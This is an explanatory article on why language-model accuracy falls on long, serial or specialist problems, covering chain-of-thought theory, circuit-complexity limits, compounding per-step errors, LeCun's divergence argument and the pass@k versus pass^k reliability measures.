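# How language model reasoning degrades on long, highly technical problems and under adversarial inputs

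## What counts as a deep question and as an adversarial input

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then on examples of the work they want from it, and the resulting system can answer questions, write programs and prove theorems. Its accuracy tends to fall when a problem needs a long derivation or knowledge that few people have. It can also fall when someone rewords a question, whether by accident or to mislead the model. Researchers discuss these failures using broad terms such as "reasoning" and "robustness", which cover several different things, so this section begins with definitions.

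### How a model writes an answer

The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The lengthened text then goes back in as input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer x₁, x₂, …, xₙ to a question q is therefore a product in which each factor depends on everything before it:

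P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Whatever the model writes becomes part of what it reads. If it is adding a column of figures and writes 298 as a subtotal, it can use that number later without working it out again. It can do the same with a wrong subtotal, such as 308. The model can later write that the subtotal was wrong and give a new one, but the wrong figure stays in the text.

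A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The technique dates from 2022. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how researchers found that models answered simple logic and mathematics problems better if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. The training is typically reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A reasoning model still produces one token at a time, like other language models. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024.

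Researchers disagree about whether the chain of thought is a record of how the model got its answer. Quanta Magazine cites work by Weiyan Shi and co-authors on openly available reasoning models, in which between 30% and 60% of the written steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions. The definition above does not depend on resolving this disagreement, because an experimenter can count and check the written steps whether or not they mirror the computation inside the network.

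### Three meanings of "deep"

People call a question deep for at least three reasons: it takes many sequential steps, it has many interdependent parts, or it needs rare specialist knowledge. These reasons have little in common, as a small example of each shows.

The serial depth of a problem is the number of steps that must follow one another, each needing the result of the last. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a task made of such steps. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. Each step is easy, so any difficulty in a fifty-turn run comes from having to do fifty of them in a row. Someone who had all the numbers at once could shorten the chain by adding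 them in pairs and then adding the pair sums. The model can't do this because the words arrive one at a time and it must report a total each turn.

Logic grids are hard because their clues have to be combined. In a typical puzzle from *Logic.py* (2025), four houses stand in a row, and each occupant has a different name, occupation, favourite kind of book and model of phone. The solver has to match these features to the houses using a list of clues. The names can be assigned to the houses in 24 ways, as can the occupations, books and phones, so there are 24⁴ = 331,776 possible arrangements. A clue such as "the doctor lives next to the person who reads fantasy" rules out some arrangements, but how much it helps depends on what the other clues rule out. One wrong placement can also lead to others, because it takes a house away from someone who belongs there. Difficulty rises steeply with size,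 and five houses with five features each allow about 25 billion arrangements. This makes such puzzles convenient for experiments, and *ZebraLogic* (2025) uses them to study how models' performance changes as complexity grows.

A question can be hard because it requires specialist knowledge, even when the answer is two lines long. One example is how many essentially different groups have exactly 1,235 elements, where a group is a set with an operation that obeys a few simple rules. Someone who knows the right lemma can answer at once. It states that there is only one group of size n exactly when n and φ(n) have no common factor greater than 1, where φ(n) is the count of the numbers up to n that share no such factor with n. Here n = 5 × 13 × 19 and φ(n) = 4 × 12 × 18 = 864, whose only prime factors are 2 and 3, so the answer is one. Without the lemma, the solution takes a page or more of argument,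 which a solver may never find. This is a mild case, since the lemma is in textbooks. The severe cases depend on a result that appeared once, in a paper that a few dozen people have read.

Real problems mix these kinds of depth. A logic grid also takes a fair number of sequential deductions, and a derivation in research mathematics may be long, tangled and obscure. When a model fails on such a derivation, researchers cannot tell from the failure alone which kind of depth caused it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from artificial tasks that vary one kind and hold the others constant.

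### Planning, execution and two kinds of accuracy

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. In their example of booking a flight, the plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, then choose on cost and travel time. Someone could make that plan perfectly and still misread the ninth flight's departure time. The running sum also isolates execution, because the experimenters supply the plan (the words to look up) and the knowledge (the dictionary). In the logic grid, the solver has to find the plan too, because the puzzle doesn't specify which clue to use next.

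It is important to distinguish failures of execution from an inability to reason because both can produce the same wrong final answer. Sinha and colleagues argue that other researchers have mistaken the first for the second in interpreting several well-known experiments, but this claim is contested.

Their two measures of success, step accuracy and task accuracy, are also easy to confuse. Step accuracy is the probability that the model carries out a single step correctly, regardless of any earlier mistakes. Task accuracy is the probability that it gets every step right. Suppose a model adding numbers in fifty steps makes one mistake, writing 308 at step 20 when the total should be 298. It then adds each remaining number correctly to the total it has. It gets 49 of the 50 steps right, or 98%, but the run fails. The run would still fail if the model later corrected its mistake, although it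 would pass if only the final total were checked.

### Why experiments must hold input length fixed

Long problems usually come with long inputs, and each step the model writes adds more text for it to read. If accuracy is lower on a fifty-step sum than on a five-step sum, the cause may be the extra steps or the extra text. Researchers cannot tell which from an experiment that increases both together.

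To isolate the effect of input length, *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) kept each problem the same and varied only the padding around it. The problems were very small puzzles. In one set, one paragraph states which room a person is in, another describes the room, and answering the question requires both. Filler text around the two paragraphs brings the input to between 250 and 3,000 tokens.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, also checked whether the models could still find the relevant text. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, could recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions padded to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the padding was blank space, and again when the experimenters blocked the model's access to the padding,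 so that only the distance between evidence and question had changed. The effect of blank space varied by task. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by seven points on school mathematics but did not fall on a simple addition task.

Those models are now old, but recent ones still have the problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave recent reasoning models olympiad mathematics problems preceded by a long passage of Shakespeare. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its chains of thought shrank to about half their length. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell only from 82.8% to 80.3% with the Shakespeare passage, but it fell to 67.0% when one message contained two unrelated problems.

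The chains of thought seem to be shorter largely because the models check their work less. In a further experiment with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of thought, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write that stretch again. The model ended its reasoning there in 21% of cases with no padding in the prompt and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding, although the reasoning up to that point was identical. Experimenters have to match lengths from the start, because the size of the loss differs too much between models and between kinds of padding for them to measure a standard penalty once and subtract it afterwards.

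### Variation between attempts

Because a sampling procedure picks each token partly at random, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. A poorly chosen token early in a derivation changes the input for everything after it. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability, and even weaker evidence of how it will perform on later attempts.

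Two measures with similar names cover repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for tasks such as customer service, is the probability that all k succeed. The two are equal when k = 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes pass@k as measuring whether retries can rescue the task and pass^k as measuring whether success is consistently reproducible.

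If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula for pass^k is simply the share of those choices that contain nothing but successes. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the formulas assume that the attempts are interchangeable, which holds only if an earlier attempt leaves nothing behind that affects a later one.

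The two can lie very far apart. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and reset the records before each of 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts. Its pass@20 was 89.35% and its pass^20 was 10.93%. On roughly 78% of the tasks, then, it succeeded at least once and failed at least once. If every task had been an even coin toss, pass^20 would have been about one in a million, so 10.93% also shows that the tasks differ: the model has some of them firmly in hand and others hardly at all. (Some of the variation comes from a simulated customer, whose replies can change from one attempt to the next.)

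Pass@k fairly describes what the user gets when a proof checker or a set of software tests can pick out the successful attempt. Without a way to tell which answer is right, a user with ten answers gains little from knowing that one of them is probably correct.

### Perturbations and adversarial inputs

A perturbation is a change to a question that leaves the correct answer the same or alters it in a known way. Renaming the people in a word problem should not change the answer. Swapping the two places in "is A south of B?" should turn a yes into a no. An adversarial input is one that someone has searched for or designed to make the model fail.

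An adversarial input differs from a perturbation in how it was chosen, and the text alone may not show which it is. An irrelevant sentence about the weather is a perturbation if an experimenter simply adds it to every question in a test, but it is adversarial if she tried five hundred sentences and kept that one because it produced a wrong answer.

Tests with the two kinds of input also measure different things. If a(x) is the probability that the model answers version x of a question correctly, average-case testing estimates the mean of a(x) over the versions that people are likely to send, while worst-case testing looks for the smallest a(x) among all the versions an attacker may use. If a model reliably answers 999 rewordings of a question correctly and always fails on the thousandth, its average-case accuracy is 99.9% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. Worst-case accuracy is what matters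 to someone facing an attacker, but it is harder to establish because a search that finds no failure may have missed one.

Some well-known tests fall between deep questions and adversarial inputs. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of graduate-level questions from nearly 1,000 experts. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%. That score is a poor estimate of GPT-4o's performance on graduate-level questions in general, because the organisers had removed the questions that models got right. The bias is weaker for models released later, because the organisers didn't select the questions based on those models' mistakes.

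Language models of late 2026 score very highly on research mathematics, including problems that had been open for years. But *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) finds that such models still fail some tasks most people would call easy.

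## Why long derivations need written steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. To produce each token, the model runs its input through the whole stack once, which is called a forward pass. Designers fix the number of layers before training, so a model has the same number for a hard question as for an easy one. This limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it has to write something down. Theorists have worked out which problems exceed this limit, and experimenters have measured how far models get without writing.

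### What one pass can compute

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and a small network then processes the result. Each layer does this for all the tokens at once and can use only the results of the layers before it. A longer input adds parallel computation to each layer, but the number of layers stays the same.

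In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each take in bits and output one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Their circuits use threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as the input gets longer and the size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Roughly, a problem is in TC⁰ if many simple units working in parallel can solve it in a fixed number of rounds.

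Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only TC⁰ problems in one pass. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any real model uses.

TC⁰ contains some substantial problems, such as multiplying two long numbers or adding up a long list of them. But it probably doesn't contain circuit evaluation, which means computing the output of a circuit of any depth from a description of its gates and its input values. If it did, it would contain every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which few theorists believe.

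### An example with five objects

Suppose five books, A to E, stand on a shelf. "Swap" exchanges the first two books, and "shift" moves the last book to the front. Starting from ABCDE, the instructions swap, shift, swap give BACDE, then EBACD, then BEACD. The same three instructions in the order swap, swap, shift give EABCD.

Now suppose the list has a thousand instructions, each of which can rearrange the five books in any way, and the question is where each book ends up. The order of the instructions matters, so a network can't just count how often each one occurs, as it could if it were adding a thousand small numbers. A better shortcut is to merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for a thousand instructions and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the network's number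 of layers is fixed.

Most complexity theorists believe that no constant-depth threshold circuit (the class TC⁰) can solve this problem for lists of every length. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A TC⁰ solution would therefore make the two classes equal. The impossibility depends on the unproven conjecture that they differ.

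A proof for a more restricted model does not need the conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers transformers that keep a fixed number of bits and round after every addition, as real hardware does. It shows that one pass of such a model stays within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates. The five-object problem is known to lie outside AC⁰, so these models must fail on it once the list is long enough.

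Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Without written steps, the models were usually right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing among five positions. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each instruction learned the task well. To test whether the written arrangements helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers also trained models to predict the same arrangements without reading them back. These models did not solve the task well, though they did much better at adding numbers modulo 7, which is a TC⁰ problem.

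### How writing lifts the limit

Each token a model writes becomes input to its first layer on the next pass. If a model tracking the order of a set of books writes down the current order after each instruction, it needs only that order and the next instruction to continue. It can therefore work through the problem in many easy passes instead of one very hard one.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can carry out any circuit of T gates if it writes T tokens. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate. On each pass, attention retrieves the two inputs to the next gate, and the feedforward network computes its output.

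The number of written steps has to grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different amounts of writing add for an input of n tokens:

- With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can follow any process that has a fixed set of states and reads its input once. The bookshelf is such a process, with 120 possible orders.
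- With a number of steps that grows as a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
- With a number of steps proportional to log n, it gains very little.

Li and colleagues' proof shows why a very terse chain of thought adds almost no computing power on a long serial problem. If a model writes log₂ n tokens and each is 0 or 1, there are only n possible chains of thought. A circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one, so the problem was already solvable in parallel.

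These theorems show that suitable weights exist. They don't show that training will find them.

### Looking up one fact through another

Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires function composition, because the result of the first lookup is the input to the second. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably when the lists are long.

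The layer draws on both lists at the same time, so it collects information about professions before it has established that John's mother is Helen. That information would therefore have to cover every possible mother. If there are n people and n possible professions, a full description of the second list takes n log₂ n bits. A layer with H attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), each producing d numbers of p bits, can collect at most H(d + 1)p bits from the list. When this limit is less than n log₂ n, at least two different lists must give the layer the same information, and it will answer some question about one of them incorrectly.

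With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the capacity is 66,048 bits. The list of professions exceeds this at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 17% over random lists and questions.

This argument doesn't apply to a two-layer model, because the first layer can find Helen and the second can look up her profession. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extends the approach to deeper networks by using a chain of L lookups. It proves that a model with L layers can't complete the chain unless its width grows as a power of the prompt length. A model with L + 1 layers can complete it with a far smaller width, and so can a one-layer model that writes L steps. Unlike the TC⁰ argument, this proof doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

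### What a few more layers add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how long a problem a network of a given depth can handle. Merging instructions in pairs, as on the bookshelf, takes about log₂ n rounds, and they showed that a transformer can do this with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for a list of 64 rearrangements and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding.)

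The same paper gives a similar construction for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, a simple model of following a chain of inferences. With 32 layers, it handles a network of 128 points, but it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or about two million in this case.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on rearrangements of five objects. For each depth they recorded the longest list on which the best model stayed at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

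layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

so doubling the length costs about five layers. On this line, 6 layers reach a length of about 23 and 24 layers reach about 310. Width helped much less. Doubling it in a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements.

### How far models get without writing

Language models learn from ordinary text rather than from millions of rearrangement puzzles, and they fall far short of what these constructions allow. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, then tested them on questions about birth years. The harder questions required following a link from one person to another before retrieving the year. Guessing would score 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and every other configuration stayed within five points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text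 removed most of the larger models' advantage.

Whether a model can combine two facts without written steps also depends on where the facts came from. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that trained GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on invented facts, so that the models couldn't have memorised the combined answers. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

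One likely reason is that a model can retrieve a fact too late in its layers to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models often retrieved the linking fact (Helen, in the example above) but didn't use it in later layers. In one of these studies, Biran and co-authors copied the model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Writing the name down has a similar effect because it gives the early layers another chance to use the name.

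In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short problems that the models had to answer immediately. In a typical two-fact question, the model must add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In one equation problem, the model is given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and must find 3da − 79, which takes four arithmetic operations. The researchers also put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1 2 3 4 5, between the question and the answer.

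| Task | Model | Immediate answer | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Sum of two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Last letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Last letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
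| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

The reasoning model Kimi K2.5 scored 39% on two-fact sums and 31% on the equations when the experimenters suppressed its chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues also cite Ryan Greenblatt's tests of commercial models, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of questions that required three linked lookups, and 34% when 300 counting tokens preceded the answer.

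In theory, filler lets the network do more work in parallel but adds no serial depth, because the model can't use it to pass a result from the last layer back to the first. Brauer and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they inspected DeepSeek V3. With filler dots, the intermediate values of the equation task appeared in the same order through the layers as without them, but spread over more positions. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. When the model got a two-fact sum wrong, both facts were usually present inside the network but their sum was missing.

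### What the theorems predict for real models

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length and solutions that are always right, while real prompts are finite and users accept some errors. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point about their own TC⁰ result, which leaves open the possibility that a transformer solves small cases easily. The bound of Chen and colleagues is even further from practice. For a two-layer model with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, it rules out a solution only for prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

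The objection is right about the short questions in the table. DeepSeek V3 has more than 40 layers, so none of the theorems here rule out its adding two atomic numbers. Its failures have more to do with what training put into the layers, and in which order, than with having too few layers.

The theory is more useful for predicting how performance changes with the length of a problem. Without written steps, accuracy should fall as serial depth rises, as the 2023 paper *Faith and Fate* found for multiplication and logic puzzles. Extra layers should help more than extra width. The experiments on rearrangements support this, and the measured number of layers needed was surprisingly close to the predicted number.

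The theory also implies that a model must write intermediate results in some form to solve a long enough serial problem, and must write more of them as the problem grows. This is compatible with the finding that many written steps have little effect on the answer, because a model can write more than it needs. It also fits Sinha and colleagues' observation that DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, can execute far more steps in one turn than DeepSeek-V3. But the proofs assume that every written step is correct, and a trained model sometimes gets one wrong.

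## How small error rates multiply over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. It then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.99, the model completes a 100-step task correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

To find the horizon length, set pⁿ equal to the required success level s and take logarithms. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

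H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole number of steps.

| Step accuracy | Task accuracy over 100 steps | 50% horizon | 90% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 3 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 11 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 106 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,932 steps | 1,054 steps |

When the error rate per step, e = 1 − p, is small, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Doubling the horizon from 64 steps to 128 requires a gain of about half a percentage point in step accuracy, and the next doubling requires only about a quarter of a point. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when the length of tasks that models can complete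 is still growing exponentially.

### LeCun's argument that language models must diverge

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that autoregressive models, which feed their own output back in as input, are a dead end. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pictured all sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun accepted that training can lower e but called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He favours systems that predict the results of possible actions and search for a sequence of them that meets a goal. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive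 LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

LeCun's n is the number of tokens rather than steps, so the predicted decay is very fast. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1%. Reasoning models often write 10,000 tokens or more before a correct answer. To succeed 90% of the time at that length, a model that fits LeCun's description could average no more than about one error per 95,000 tokens. Either models are that accurate, or LeCun's description is wrong.

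Miranda identifies three premises in the argument: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them.

### A constant error rate

Some tokens are much easier to get right than others. In a written calculation, a model is more likely to slip on a digit of the result than on the word "therefore". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, base their reply to LeCun on this difference. They cite work by Fang and co-authors, who compared how well a model predicts each token when it can read a long stretch of the preceding text and when it can read only a short one. The longer context made a large difference for about 9% of tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues treat these as the decisive ones and give them a separate error rate:

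P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of decisive tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the rest. If 90 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are decisive, and the error rates are 1% for those and 0.001% for the others, the formula gives a 40% chance that the answer is correct. If every token had a 1% error rate, the chance would be 0.004%.

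This is a large improvement, but the decay is still exponential if the decisive share stays at 9%. Doubling the answer to 2,000 tokens lowers the chance from 40% to 16%. The decay is slower than exponential only if k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest it does, because even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of critical decisions. If k grows like log n, accuracy falls only as a power of n, and if k stops growing, accuracy levels off. But they also describe the decisive share as stable, which would make k grow in proportion to n. They acknowledge that their curves are not fitted to data and that nobody has measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark.

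It is also doubtful that the 9% are the right tokens. In "47 + 38 = 85", the digits of the answer depend only on the few tokens just before them, so Fang's measure would probably miss them, even though a wrong digit would ruin the calculation.

A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), argues that errors also fall into a few recurring types. It cites tests of 14 models on short programming problems, in which two types, AssertionError and NameError, made up 86.35% of failures. This evidence is weaker than it looks because an AssertionError in such tests usually means only that the program gave the wrong output, which can happen for many reasons.

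The error rate can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on the running-sum task, requiring them to give each total without writing any working. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Step accuracy fell during the run, partly because of self-conditioning, so the long task was harder than pⁿ implies with a constant p.

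### Independent errors

LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Errors often cluster. If a model misreads a condition at the start of a problem, it may go wrong in a dozen later places, while another attempt that reads the condition correctly has none of those errors. Arbuzov and colleagues describe how a model that makes one decisive mistake then writes sentences that agree with it, producing text that is fluent but wrong.

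For a given average error rate, more runs are error-free when errors cluster in some of the runs. If every run has a 1% error rate per step, 37% of 100-step runs are error-free. If half the runs have a rate of zero and the other half have a rate of 2%, the average is the same but 57% are error-free, because more of the errors fall in runs that have already failed.

### No recovery

A model that checks its work can catch some errors before they affect the answer. If it catches and repairs 90% of them, a per-step error rate of 1% becomes an effective rate of 0.1%. Accuracy still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, and task accuracy over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

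The calculation assumes that checking introduces no errors. If the model also changes 0.5% of its correct steps into wrong ones, the effective error rate is about 0.6% and the horizon is about 116 steps. Even a small rate of false alarms can undo most of the benefit of checking, because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones.

People disputed this premise soon after LeCun made the argument. In the 2023 discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, the essayist Gwern pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can state a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of a correct result can therefore rise as the text gets longer, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow.

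Another participant defended a different version of the argument, which supposes that each token a model writes is, on average, 1% less probable as human writing than a token a person would have written. After 1,000 tokens, the passage is only about 1/23,000 as probable as a typical human one. It is then unlike the training data, which contains few examples of how to continue it. The participant had played chess with GPT-4, which made legal moves until about move 30, then stopped tracking the board correctly and proposed three illegal moves.

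This argument shows that long outputs become unusual, but an unusual text can still be correct. The participant who made it also conceded that some abilities might never break down. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, so a model can learn to continue correctly after a slip. Scientific papers rarely include false starts, so a model has fewer examples of recovering in the middle of a derivation. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to supply such examples, by training a reasoning model on text it wrote itself, including attempts in which it made a mistake and recovered.

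In the simplest model with recovery, a system is either on track or off track. At each step, an on-track system goes off track with probability e, and an off-track system returns with probability r. Over a long run, the chance that the system is on track settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e = 1% and r = 10%, the chance is 91% after either 100 or 10,000 steps. To test how much recovery matters, Miranda suggests comparing this model with (1 − e)ⁿ on systems that use a proof checker to detect errors, but has not reported results. The two models define success differently. The one with recovery counts a run as successful if it ends on track, while task accuracy requires every step to be correct.

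LeCun's formula is valid under its assumptions, but it doesn't show that autoregressive models are doomed. It doesn't estimate e, so it can't predict the length at which models will fail. Models have also kept completing longer runs. Sinha and colleagues report that GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of the running sum in one turn. With an unrepaired error rate of 1% per step, a model would complete a run of that length less than once in a billion attempts.

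### Average accuracy on long procedures

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tests how accuracy changes with the number of steps. Each problem gives the model two numbers and a list of instructions, such as "S3 = S1 + S2" and "S4 = S3 − S2", and asks for the last value. The instructions specify every operation, so the model only has to execute them. The lists have 5 to 95 steps. Some use a single operation throughout, while others mix addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the harder versions, a step can use any of the previous seven values.

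The researchers ran 15 openly available models:

- DeepSeek-V3.2, and three smaller models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs (R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 14B)
- Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-14B
- Mistral-7B-Instruct, Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning and Magistral-Small
- Olmo-3-7B-Think, OpenThinker2-7B, Sarvam-30B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B
- gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5

Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones, but pⁿ predicts a far steeper fall. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps implies a per-step accuracy of about 91.2%. At that rate, only about 0.015% of 95-step runs would succeed, compared with the measured 20%.

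Averaging can produce this result even if every model obeys the law exactly. Suppose step accuracy is 99.46% in a third of cases and 85.6% in the rest. The stronger cases succeed 97% of the time over 5 steps and 60% over 95. The weaker ones succeed 46% of the time over 5 steps and almost never over 95. The overall averages are 63% and 20%, the same as the measured figures. The weaker cases lower the average on short procedures, but almost all of them fail on long ones, where the average therefore falls only about as fast as the stronger cases' success rate.

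Many other mixtures would fit equally well, but the results do vary as this explanation requires. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B scored very low at every length, while six other models started higher and lost more than 55 points. Accuracy fell by about 24 points when steps could use any of the previous seven values rather than only the latest.

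Some long procedures are also easier to get right than their length suggests, because Panda and colleagues scored only the final answer. When a step can use any of several earlier values, some values are never used to compute the result, so errors in them don't affect it. When the starting numbers are between 0 and 1, a long series of multiplications gives an answer that rounds to 0.000, which a model can get right despite several errors.

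Some failures were missing or unreadable final answers rather than arithmetic errors. The share of responses with a readable final answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, with drops of 61 points for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 13 for gpt-oss-120b. Models also hardly ever gave a correct final answer after first giving a wrong one. Counting a problem as solved if any of the model's answers was right raised accuracy by only about 0.03 points. Models may still have corrected errors in their working, since this comparison covers only the answers they marked as final.

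### Sudden failure on short chains

Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling faster than pⁿ. Their nine algebra tests each make problems harder in a different way. In the test of sequential steps, a model starts with a small number and carries out 1 to 12 additions, subtractions or multiplications, each combining the previous result with another number. The prompt tells the model to work step by step.

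The seven models were Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini. All are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o Mini scored 100% on chains of up to four steps and 0% on every longer chain. Most of the others failed by step 7. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 solved some nine-step problems, but every model scored 0% by step 11 or 12.

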